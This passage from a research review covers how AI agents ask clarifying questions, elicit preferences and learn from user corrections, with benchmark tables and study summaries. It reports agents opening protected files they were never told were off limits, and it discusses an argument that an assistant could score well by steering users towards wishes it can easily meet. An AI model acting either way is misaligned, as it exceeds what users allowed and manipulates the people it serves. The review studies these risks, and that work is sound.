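The first two columns of figures below come from 100 tasks that involve using software tools. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds in at least one of three tries. For the other columns, a language model looked for faults in every trial that contained a question.

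| Model | Solved, no questions allowed | Solved, questions allowed | Asked too much | Asked too little | Poor question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 15% | 25% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 38% | 21% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 12% | 27% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 22% | 25% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 8% | 31% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. The figures for asking too little are probably too low, because they leave out trials in which a model never asked anything. On a set of software tasks, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions. All five models are now at least a generation old.

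The most common fault was the compound question, which asks for several things at once. A user can easily answer one part and overlook another, and the agent may not notice. But compound questions aren't always a mistake, since a busy person may prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions. GPT-5.2's questions had a quality fault in nearly every trial and still helped as much as any other model's.

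The instructions an agent receives change how often it asks questions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 trials, and its partial progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It therefore gained more per question with the busy executive but finished less of the work.

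### Failures that answers could fix

Some failures would remain even if every question got a perfect reply. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, combining each model with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. Each task had a complete version and six versions with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Success meant finishing the task without breaking any constraint.

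The researchers estimated the effect of replies, because nobody answered the agents' questions. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the same system's average result on the complete version. For example, suppose a system succeeds on 10% of incomplete tasks and 80% of complete ones, and it asks in 30% of the incomplete runs, all of which fail. Its estimated success rate with replies is 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34%.

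| What is unclear | Observed success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Replies would help most when the goal is missing, probably because an agent with no stated goal can tell that it has a problem. When the constraints are missing, the request looks complete. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than when they had all the information, and broke at least one unstated rule every time, for example by opening a protected file. The estimated gain of 3.2 points from replies implies that agents asked in only about one run in 25.

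Calling a run a failure because the agent broke an unstated rule is somewhat harsh, but users do leave such rules out, and they are unlikely to be happy with an agent that has read their private files. The estimates are also generous, because they assume that one question on any topic would recover all the missing information. Better-trained agents could gain more than AM-Bench suggests, since the method only counts questions that agents already ask.

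Agents asked clarifying questions in 26.6% of incomplete runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A developer may therefore be able to get an agent to ask much more often by changing the harness, without training the model.

### Users who know the answer and always reply

The simulated users in this research are unusually helpful because they know exactly what they want, answer every reasonable question and don't get annoyed. Most are played by assistant models, and Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistant models are worse at playing users. Developers train assistants to write complete, tidy and cooperative messages, while real users leave things out, reveal what they want gradually and stop replying when they have had enough.

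Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model called UserLM to predict what the user would write next, using about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat and a short summary of what each user was trying to do. UserLM's opening messages were about as varied in vocabulary as real ones, and much more varied than GPT-4o's. When UserLM took over the user's part in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's success as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

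The same assistant therefore scores 17 points higher with a cooperative user than with a more realistic one. This gap may overstate the effect of user realism, because UserLM could sometimes have described a task too badly for any assistant to solve. Still, the scores of CIGAsk, CLEAT and CLARITI are best read as results with an ideal user.

Poor replies from the simulated user can also spoil the training. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the simulated user, and only one of the eight replies they checked by hand matched what the user was supposed to mean. For example, when the assistant asked which expense to use, the smaller model named research and development instead of administrative costs. The assistant trained with this model asked clarifying questions about 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for the one trained with GPT-4o, because even its good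 questions often went unrewarded. A somewhat larger model gave replies that matched the intended meaning in all eight cases, and training with it worked nearly as well as with GPT-4o.

Researchers also have to stop the simulated user from being too helpful. If it reveals everything when the assistant says, "Tell me more", the assistant will learn to say only that. Deng and colleagues use what they call a strict simulator, which gives information only in reply to a specific question, and Li and colleagues instruct theirs to push back on vague questions. This prevents the shortcut but makes the simulated user less realistic in another way, because people often say something useful when asked to explain more, just as they repeat or rephrase themselves after "Huh?"

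### A trial with 76 people

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant with simulated users and tested it with people. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, split them into individual details and hid up to 15 details from each. The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, received a short request containing the remaining details and asked a simulated user about what was missing. It then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the description contained, so recovering six of ten gave a reward of 0.6.

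With a simulated user who answered everything, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details, compared with 28% before training. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered 14%, about the same as the untrained assistant under that restriction, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with users who might stop answering at any moment, expecting it to learn to ask the most important questions first. With impatient users, this version did no better than the one trained on patient users.

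In the human study, each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image that matched it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Everyone used both the trained and the untrained assistant, but didn't choose which one they used each time. The researchers registered their study plan in advance.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
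| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The skill carried over from simulated users to people, who got closer matches in less time. The gain in similarity was nearly twice as large with people as with simulated users, but both gains were small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nobody asked the participants whether they preferred the images.

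People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more words. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, but they might also have stopped because the longer questions were more tiring. The study compares the assistant only with the same model before training, so it doesn't show whether the assistant asks better questions than a leading model would.

Like the directors in the Lego experiment, the participants could answer any question by looking at the target, so the result may not carry over to users who are still working out what they want.

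### What is still missing compared with human repair

Most of these models ask questions only before they produce anything. CLARITI writes all its questions at once and gets one round of answers, so it can't follow up on a surprising reply. Deng and colleagues' model can step in during the work, and CLEAT can ask again at later points. But an agent often has no sign that it has misread a request, as with AM-Bench's unstated constraints. The user then has to correct the misunderstanding after seeing the agent's response, which is called a third-position repair. In CIGAsk and the image experiment, the conversation ends when the assistant delivers its result, so neither model gets practice responding to such a correction.

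The models also give users little evidence of what they have understood. Participants in the image study never saw the description the assistant compiled from their answers, so they could discover a misunderstanding only from the finished image. Showing them the description first would have let them accept or correct it, although they would have had to read it.

CIGAsk occasionally makes a restricted offer, like "She had a boy?" Given a trivia question about a gangster due for release from prison, it asked whether the user meant release from Alcatraz in November 1939. But if the model restates the request without asking anything, Li and colleagues count that as a failed question, because their simulated user has nothing to answer. A person might well take such a restatement as an invitation to confirm or correct it. In the image study, the trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions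 than the untrained one, and people's answers were about 17 words longer.

Rewarding models for the information they gain encourages them to ask "Which one?" rather than offer a guess. Suppose a request has four equally likely meanings. "Which one?" yields two bits if the user answers accurately, while "Do you mean the first?" yields only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is usually "no". When the model is already 90% sure of one meaning, offering that meaning is more natural, since the user will probably need only one word to answer. But "Which one?" still reveals at least as much, so a reward based on information alone never scores the offer higher.

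Developers could teach a model to do more of the work of clarifying a request, as human listeners tend to, by subtracting a small amount from its reward for every word the user has to read or write. CIGAsk penalizes questions about clear requests, but the penalty is the same whether the user has to reply with one word or fifty.

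## Does interviewing people reveal what they want better than comparisons do?

An assistant can ask a clarifying question to find out what one request means, but some preferences apply to many requests. If the board-report user always dislikes jargon, an assistant that learns this once needn't ask every month. Researchers have tried several ways to learn such lasting preferences, including interviews, carefully chosen comparisons and mixtures of the two. They usually judge a method by how well it predicts the person's later choices.

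### Five-minute interviews

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like email addresses. People disagreed enough to make an interview worthwhile. Their answers to a typical test question had an entropy of 0.77 bits, where 1 bit would mean an even split.

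The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of six methods. The first three in the table are interviews.

| Method | What the person did |
|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | Answered questions such as what hobbies they enjoy and why |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered questions such as whether they like reading about health |
| Invented examples | Judged cases that GPT-4 made up, such as an article on fusion cooking |
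| Written description | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences, without any questions |
| Random examples | Judged articles drawn from a collection of 160,000 |
| Varied examples | Judged articles drawn in turn from 15 different groups in that collection |

The last two methods were available only for articles. Afterwards, everyone answered yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the record of each session to predict the answers. A method scored well if it quickly raised the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answers.

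Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, although there were too few participants to be sure of the result for the stolen bread. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than either method of picking existing examples. For email addresses, only the invented examples clearly improved on predicting without any information about the person. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often found them less demanding.

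People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant in the email task wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". That person probably hadn't thought of universities. An interviewer can fill this kind of gap by offering an example.

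This study shows that interviews can beat unaided descriptions and judgments of single examples, but it doesn't show whether they beat pairwise comparisons, which none of its six methods used. The interviews also lacked much of the repair that ordinary conversation relies on. The instructions told people not to ask follow-up questions because the chatbot couldn't respond to them, so someone who didn't understand a question could skip it or guess but couldn't ask for clarification.

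### Working out what to ask next

Language models can generate many sensible questions, but they may choose badly among them. In one dialogue in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), the user said they liked something, and GPT-3.5 asked for more detail about it, then repeated the question. It had no record of what was still uncertain about the user's preferences.

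Several methods supply that record by keeping an explicit probability for each thing the person might want. They can then score a question before asking it:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied this to shopping. The system starts with ten products of one type, such as phone cases, and treats each as equally likely to be the one the user wants. GPT-4 generates eight yes-or-no questions and marks which answer to each would fit each product. The user answers the question with the highest expected gain, and the system rules out the products that don't fit the reply.

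A question that divides the ten products evenly gains one bit of information, while a question that is true of only one product gains 0.47 bits on average. Three ideal questions can divide the products into eight groups, which gives the system an 80% chance of picking the right product, and a fourth can identify it with certainty. In 150 simulated shopping tasks, the system did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions of its own choosing. But GPT-4 also simulated the shoppers, each of whom wanted one particular product and knew which one it was.

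Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with real people in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. Their system, OPEN, first has GPT-4 list ten features that might matter to someone choosing a news article, such as whether it discusses science. OPEN models how much the person likes an article as a sum of feature weights, and keeps a range of plausible values for each weight. It chooses the comparison with the highest expected information gain. Each option combines two features, and GPT-4 turns the options into an ordinary question with two sample articles. After each answer, OPEN updates the weights using the Bradley–Terry model.

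The weights matter because a ranking isn't enough to predict choices. Suppose two readers both rank science above politics and politics above sport. One gives them weights of 4, 3 and 2, and the other 6, 3 and 2. If they had to choose between an article about science and one about the politics of sport, the first reader would tend to choose the politics of sport (3 + 2 against 4), and the second would tend to choose science (6 against 3 + 2). When Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the features themselves, the rankings predicted their choices poorly, so people may know what matters to them without knowing how much.

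About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN learned more from its own comparisons than from ones GPT-4 chose alone. It also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did when both used the same answers. People did significantly worse when they saw the features as a list without GPT-4's wording. One of them wrote, "I was thoroughly confused, however I think I figured it out".

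This is the most direct human evidence on interviews and comparisons, and it is mixed. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than comparisons chosen by either OPEN or GPT-4. But OPEN did better still when it both chose the comparisons and made the predictions. OPEN couldn't use open-ended answers, so nobody tested combining those answers with explicit probabilities. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a current one might make much better use of what people say.

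The open-ended interviews also annoyed some people. One complained that the chatbot ignored parts of their answers "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept repeating the same question. People reported about the same mental effort with every method, including comparisons.

### Comparisons that people can answer reliably

Expected information gain can favour a comparison that looks useful on paper but is hard for a person to answer. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. They represent what a person wants as an ideal point and make the answer noisier as the items get further from it:

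P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((b − a) / (σ√(a² + b²)))

Here a and b are the squared distances of A and B from the ideal, and σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose a user's ideal report has 21 pages and the assistant's best guess is 20. With σ at 0.5, the user picks the draft closer to their ideal 88% of the time when the drafts have 19 and 21 pages. This falls to 63% when they have 19.9 and 20.1 pages, because the user can hardly tell them apart. It is also 63% when they have 10 and 30 pages, because neither is close to what the user wants.

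Nadagouda and colleagues use this to design pairs whose two options lie on either side of the current best guess, a moderate distance apart. The formula is an assumption about people, and the right distance will depend on what they are comparing. But it gives developers a reason not to choose pairs at random, since a user would often find both answers in a random pair equally useless.

### Training a model to interview

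The methods so far calculate, during the conversation, which question to ask. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) instead train a model beforehand to ask good questions. A language model first writes a profile of someone's taste in films from their ratings. Another model then orders the facts in the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each.

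They then delete the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. The favourite directors might go first, then the kind of humour, and finally the genres, until the profile is empty. At each stage they keep the partial profile and the question that would recover the deleted fact. A smaller model learns to produce that question from the partial profile. In use, it starts from an empty profile and asks about genres before directors.

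They let the trained model ask up to ten questions, then compared the profile it built with the original using two measures of shared wording, ROUGE and BLEU. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49. Keeping the questions in the profile along with the answers helped the trained model avoid repeating itself, but it made the untrained model worse because the new questions that model came up with weren't useful.

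All the answers came from a simulated user, which could answer only if the information was in the profile. The model was therefore partly learning what these profiles usually contain. A real film lover might care most about something no profile mentions, such as whether a dog dies in the film. The scores also measure how well the model recovered a description, which can be accurate without predicting what someone will watch tonight.

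### How many comparisons is a sentence worth?

Comparisons and language can also work together. In Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues' *LILO* (2026), a decision maker comments in ordinary language on the results of experiments, such as car designs that differ in weight and safety. A language model uses the comments to predict which result the decision maker would prefer in each of many pairs. A statistical model fits a score to these predictions, tracks the score's uncertainty, and proposes the next designs to try.

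A single comment can settle many comparisons. Ten designs form 45 pairs, and a remark such as "safety comes first, and weight only matters if two designs are equally safe" could decide all of them. Someone judging one pair at a time would reveal that rule only gradually.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on ten problems with known scoring rules. With one message per round, LILO could do better than methods that received 8 to 16 comparisons per round. Its advantage was largest at the start, and the other methods caught up in later rounds. LILO also received an answer about the decision maker's general goals before the first round, and this probably contributed to its early lead.

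A language model wrote all of these messages in place of a person. It played the decision maker and was given a written description of the scoring rule. In the main experiments, the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the comments and interpreted them, so speaker and listener were unusually likely to use words in the same way. The comparisons were also free of errors, which helped the comparison method. The result is therefore an estimate of how much a sentence can convey when the speaker knows exactly what they want and says it clearly, which few people can do.

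LILO doesn't do away with comparisons either. Asking the decision maker for comments in ordinary language was the better way to get information, but a language model then used those comments to judge pairs, and the statistical model learned from its judgments. When Kobalczyk and colleagues had the language model turn the comments directly into numerical scores instead, the results were worse.

### Adding a reason to a choice

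A person could also add a short reason to a comparison to show which difference mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps, using the example of a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two objects. If the larger object is always red in training, the learner can explain every choice by colour and will pick the wrong object when the colours are swapped.

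Their method, ReCouPLe, turns both the robot's movements and the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into lists of numbers. It splits the representation of each movement into a part that lines up with the reason and a remainder. The reward then splits in the same way:

reward = part explained by the reason + remainder

Training makes the first part account for the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the two options' remainders to be equal, so colour can't explain the choice.

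The table shows how often the learned reward favoured the right movement after the colours were swapped. Each learner trained on two tasks, and the larger cube was a different colour in each. The first two columns of results come from learners that received the objects' positions and properties as data, and the last two from learners that saw images.

| Training | Picking up | Placing | Picking up, from images | Pushing, from images |
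|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Reasons added as an extra label | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |

The 17% is far below chance because the learner was mostly following colour. Adding the reasons to the training data helped much less than using them to separate what mattered from what didn't. People may not need to give a reason for every choice, since ReCouPLe still got 78% on the first task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. With four tasks and no images, however, it scored 86% on pulling, compared with 91% for comparisons alone.

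These reasons came from a program too, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. People give vague, incomplete or wrong reasons, so a method that forces the learner to attribute a choice to the stated reason could mislead it. If the board-report user chose a draft for its plainness but said "it's shorter", ReCouPLe would push the learner towards shorter drafts.

### Showing people what the model has concluded

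In *From Weights to Words* (July 2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas let people catch this kind of error by showing them what a model would infer from each choice and letting them correct it. If this method were applied to the board report, a user who chose the short, plain draft might see "You value conciseness" and "You value clarity", and remove the first.

The system needs a list of things people might care about, so a language model reads many pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each side. It then condenses these reasons into a few named dimensions, such as privacy, efficiency and social harmony for moral dilemmas, or humour, suspense and emotional depth for films. The system works out how strongly each option expresses each dimension. Each option is represented by 4,096 numbers, and the system links each dimension's name to a direction in the space of those numbers. These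 links let it translate a change in the model into words and a person's correction back into a change in the model.

In two experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, and everyone made 20 choices. The first group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups also saw three inferences about their preferences on the dimensions where the options differed most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". The second group could affirm or remove each inference, and the third could move it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

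The inferences closely fit the pattern of conversational repair. The person makes a choice, the model presents an interpretation of it, as a listener's reply does, and the person accepts the interpretation or corrects it in third position. Each inference is also a restricted offer, which the person can confirm with a single click.

The researchers tested how well the model predicted each of a person's choices from their other choices. They also asked people to choose between two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used the feedback and one from a model that didn't, and to rate two predictions, one from each model, mostly on pairs where the models disagreed. For the group that only made choices, they tested whether ten named dimensions worked better than ten random directions.

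| Group | Subject | Change in accuracy | Preference for its summary | Difference in prediction ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chose (named against random dimensions) | Dilemmas | +8.1 points | Not tested | +1.46 |
| | Films | +6.8 points | Not tested | +2.17 |
| Affirmed or removed inferences | Dilemmas | +4.5 points | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| | Films | −0.7 points | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Edited inferences | Dilemmas | +2.3 points | +0.64 | +0.81 |
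| | Films | +2.6 points | +1.37 | +0.52 |

Positive numbers favour the named dimensions in the first two rows, and the model with feedback in the rest. All the results were statistically significant except the −0.7.

Feedback improved accuracy in three out of four cases, beyond the gain from the named dimensions. It helped most after only a few choices, and less as more came in. We would expect this if an inference gives the model information early on that it would otherwise have to learn from many comparisons.

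The named dimensions added more than the feedback did, and they needed no extra work from anyone. But random directions are a weak baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method that picks the ten directions along which options vary most. The named dimensions did better than this method on dilemmas and about as well on films. For films, then, the names made the model easier to inspect and correct but no more accurate.

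The most troubling result came from the film group that affirmed or removed inferences. They clearly preferred the summary that used their feedback and rated its predictions higher, but the feedback hadn't made the model any more accurate. This mismatch may have arisen because people recognised statements they had just approved, or because the researchers adjusted the model's settings before calculating accuracy, while people judged summaries made with the original settings. Either way, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with everyday recommendations, a person's feeling that a model has understood them is weak evidence that it has.

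The corrections also took effort, since people in the second and third groups had up to 60 inferences to check over 20 choices. The study doesn't test whether spending the same time on more choices would have produced a similar gain. The model had also already picked a level for every inference, so a hurried participant could leave a wrong level in place.

People also could correct only what was on the list. Someone who chose a film because their sister was in it could remove all three inferences but couldn't add the right one. This would probably be a bigger problem for AI assistants. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to assistants' answers, though they didn't test the resulting dimensions with people. The 15 dimensions it found, including conciseness and structure, captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

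### What if there is no settled preference to find?

All these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, which psychologists have doubted for decades. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* summarises the case, which Paul Slovic set out in 1995 under the name "the construction of preference". On this view, people put a preference together when someone asks, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options they already hold.

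The form of a question can reverse the answer. In the best-known example, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, people may choose A over B yet give B the higher number when they rate the two separately. If preferences were settled, both methods would put the same option first. Wording also matters, since people respond differently to a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. The order of the options and the presence of irrelevant ones can also change what people choose.

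This is a serious problem for interviews because the interviewer's questions determine what the user thinks about. An assistant that asks "Do you find long reports tiring?" draws attention to length before the user has thought about jargon. The inferences in *From Weights to Words* could have the same effect. Someone who has just read "You prioritize moral integrity" may weigh integrity more heavily in the next dilemma.

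People's stated preferences may also differ from their choices, as with the email participant who accepted ".edu" and the readers whose rankings predicted their choices poorly. The choice isn't always right. A rater might sincerely value brevity and still pick the longer answer out of habit, and a learner that relied only on choices would learn the habit.

Comparisons have these problems too, since a comparison is also a question with a particular form, order and set of options. Interviews and comparisons differ in how easily anyone can see that something is wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this using choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected. Annotators didn't detect swapped preferences, and reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no change on standard quality measures. A developer could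 therefore collect comparisons that people would not stand by and never find out.

Inconsistent choices can also look like a mild but settled preference. Suppose a user wants short reports before meetings and full ones the rest of the time, and 60% of the comparisons come before meetings. The user then chooses the short report 60% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices would give a small gap of 0.4 in favour of short reports, although the user had a strong preference each time. More comparisons would only make that estimate more precise, unless the data also included when the meetings were. An interviewer could ask the user whether the choice depends on anything.

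Interviews have an advantage because when people put what they want into words, someone can notice a contradiction and ask about it. A system that had recorded the rule about ".com or co.uk" could have responded to the ".edu" choice by asking whether universities were an exception. This didn't happen in Li, Tamkin and colleagues' study, where the interview ended before the test cases appeared. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends related safeguards, such as checking choices for consistency and having people state their criteria before they answer. Stating criteria first may itself shape the answer, but it leaves a record of what the person was trying to judge.

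A more basic objection is that an assistant could satisfy people by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if preferences form during an interaction, the system helps produce the signals that developers train it to satisfy. An assistant could then score highly on satisfying expressed preferences either by respecting people's judgment or by steering them towards wishes it can easily meet. An interviewer that talks with someone for months would have far more opportunity to steer them than a form with two buttons.

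Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for such an effect and didn't find one. People who had been interviewed answered the test questions in about the same proportions as people who had written a description. This is reassuring evidence that five minutes with GPT-4 doesn't change people's preferences, but the groups were small and contained different people, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out. A stronger test would record the same people's choices before an interview, just after it and a few weeks later, using interviewers that emphasised different considerations. If the interviews only revealed existing preferences, people's later choices shouldn't depend on which interviewer they had.

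## Can models learn from the corrections people make?

Many users won't sit through an interview, but they do correct an assistant when it gets something wrong. "No, the length was fine, I meant the jargon" is a third-position repair that the developer gets without asking for it. Normally it improves only the report being corrected. Researchers now also use such messages as training data, so that the model does better when someone makes a similar request.

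### Understanding a correction at all

A model can't learn from a correction it doesn't understand. In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) tested whether models understand corrections, using a virtual table of unmarked blocks. A person tells a robot which block to move, the robot points to the wrong one, and the person corrects it, sometimes with as little as "The right one!" To understand such a short correction, a listener has to combine it with the original instruction and the robot's mistake.

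The researchers collected 795 of these dialogues and had 22 people and three models work out which block the speaker meant. They had trained two of the models, LLaVA and Idefics2, on similar dialogues.

| | Right block from the instruction alone | Right block after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| LLaVA, trained | 16% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% |
| Idefics2, trained | 21% | 43% |

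The people were overhearers who read someone else's dialogue and couldn't ask about it, so 75% is probably not the best people can do.

The training method also mattered. By default, a model learns to reproduce every part of a dialogue, including the robot's wrong choice. When Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues let the models see the wrong choice but trained them only on the final answer, accuracy after a correction rose from 44% to 54% for LLaVA and from 26% to 47% for Idefics2.

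These models are from 2024 or earlier, and recent ones handle corrections in text much better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash real users' complaints about earlier answers. Its revisions addressed the complaint in 89% of cases, compared with 70% when it revised without seeing the complaint.

### Rescoring an answer after a complaint

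Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model. In one example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The method has four steps:

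1. Record how probable each token of the answer was, given only the request.
2. Show the same model the request again together with the user's complaint, and tell it to let this future message guide its answer.
3. Have the model go through its old answer, without writing a new one, and work out how probable each token would be now.
4. Train the model, without the complaint in view, to make the tokens that gained probability more likely and those that lost it less likely.

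The signal for each token is

log P(token, having seen the follow-up) − log P(token, without it)

The table works this out for the example with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |
| , | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 70% | 60% | −0.15 |
| is | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| wet | 95% | 95% | 0 |

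Nearly all the blame falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped. After the comma, some sentence has to follow, so the later words change little. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES". The user's words help locate the mistake, and nobody has to write a better answer or fit a reward model.

The researchers call this self-distillation. In distillation, one model learns to match another's probabilities, but here the model learns to match the probabilities it produces itself after reading the follow-up.

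They also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the signal measures how much the user values the answer. One assumption is that rescoring works like Bayesian updating, so an answer becomes more probable if the follow-up was likely to come after it. This assumption fits complaints badly. People say "I said YES or NO only" mostly after an answer that is too long, so strict updating would make the long answer more probable. In practice, the method depends on the model following the prompt's instruction to treat the message as advice.

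### Gains from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat chosen because users reacted to the answers. These conversations gave about 50,000 examples, each with the conversation so far, an answer and the user's follow-up. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including a version trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random.

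| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (Arena-Hard v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent for the selected conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on general requests, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. Imitation doesn't explain the gains. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, and when Qwen3-4B learned only to copy them, its score on general requests fell to 18.9.

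A version trained with the follow-ups shuffled between conversations would show how much of the improvement came from what users said. Testing the models with people would also help, since none of these benchmarks measures how often a user has to correct the model.

A follow-up may also explain too little for a model to learn much from it. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that work through many steps. Its teacher sees what happened right after a step, how the whole task turned out and a written diagnosis. A teacher that saw only what happened next did 4.5 points worse, while one that saw only the diagnosis did 1.0 point worse. The comparison with user follow-ups is loose, because what an agent sees next may be a program's output instead of a user's remark.

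### Keeping only the verdict

A simpler approach is to reduce each follow-up to approval or disapproval. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) did this in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, using a version of the tangram task. A person described three to five of ten figures, and a model tried to select them over several turns. Afterwards, the original version of the model classified each follow-up as positive or negative. It could often do this without understanding the figures, because "great" and "try again" mean much the same in any task.

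After six rounds of play and training, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. When the untrained model played again in the last round, its success rate was 33%, so the improvement didn't come from people learning how to talk to the model. Pairs of people succeeded in every game.

The best version learned only from moves that users approved of. Adding the disapproved moves made the results worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that disapproval rules out one move but leaves too many others possible. Their method causes part of this problem, because it records a message such as "no, the other one" only as "negative" and so loses the better move that the user identified. Approvals alone produced a large gain here, but the game has a fixed target that users can recognise at once.

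### Turning the words into better answers

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the content of users' corrections to train a model. The model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up, then trains on a pairwise comparison that ranks the rewrite above the original.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on WildChat requests and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons and the trained model won 52.0%. A version trained on new answers written without the user's follow-up won 46.3%, so most of the gain came from training on better answers, and about six points came from the follow-ups. Ten people who judged a sample preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

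Corrections that only point to the problem can help too. In a separate experiment, simulated users told the model which step of a maths solution seemed wrong but not how to fix it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without the complaint in its prompt, and trained two small models to imitate those answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has long, detailed requests. The scores below are for training on WildChat.

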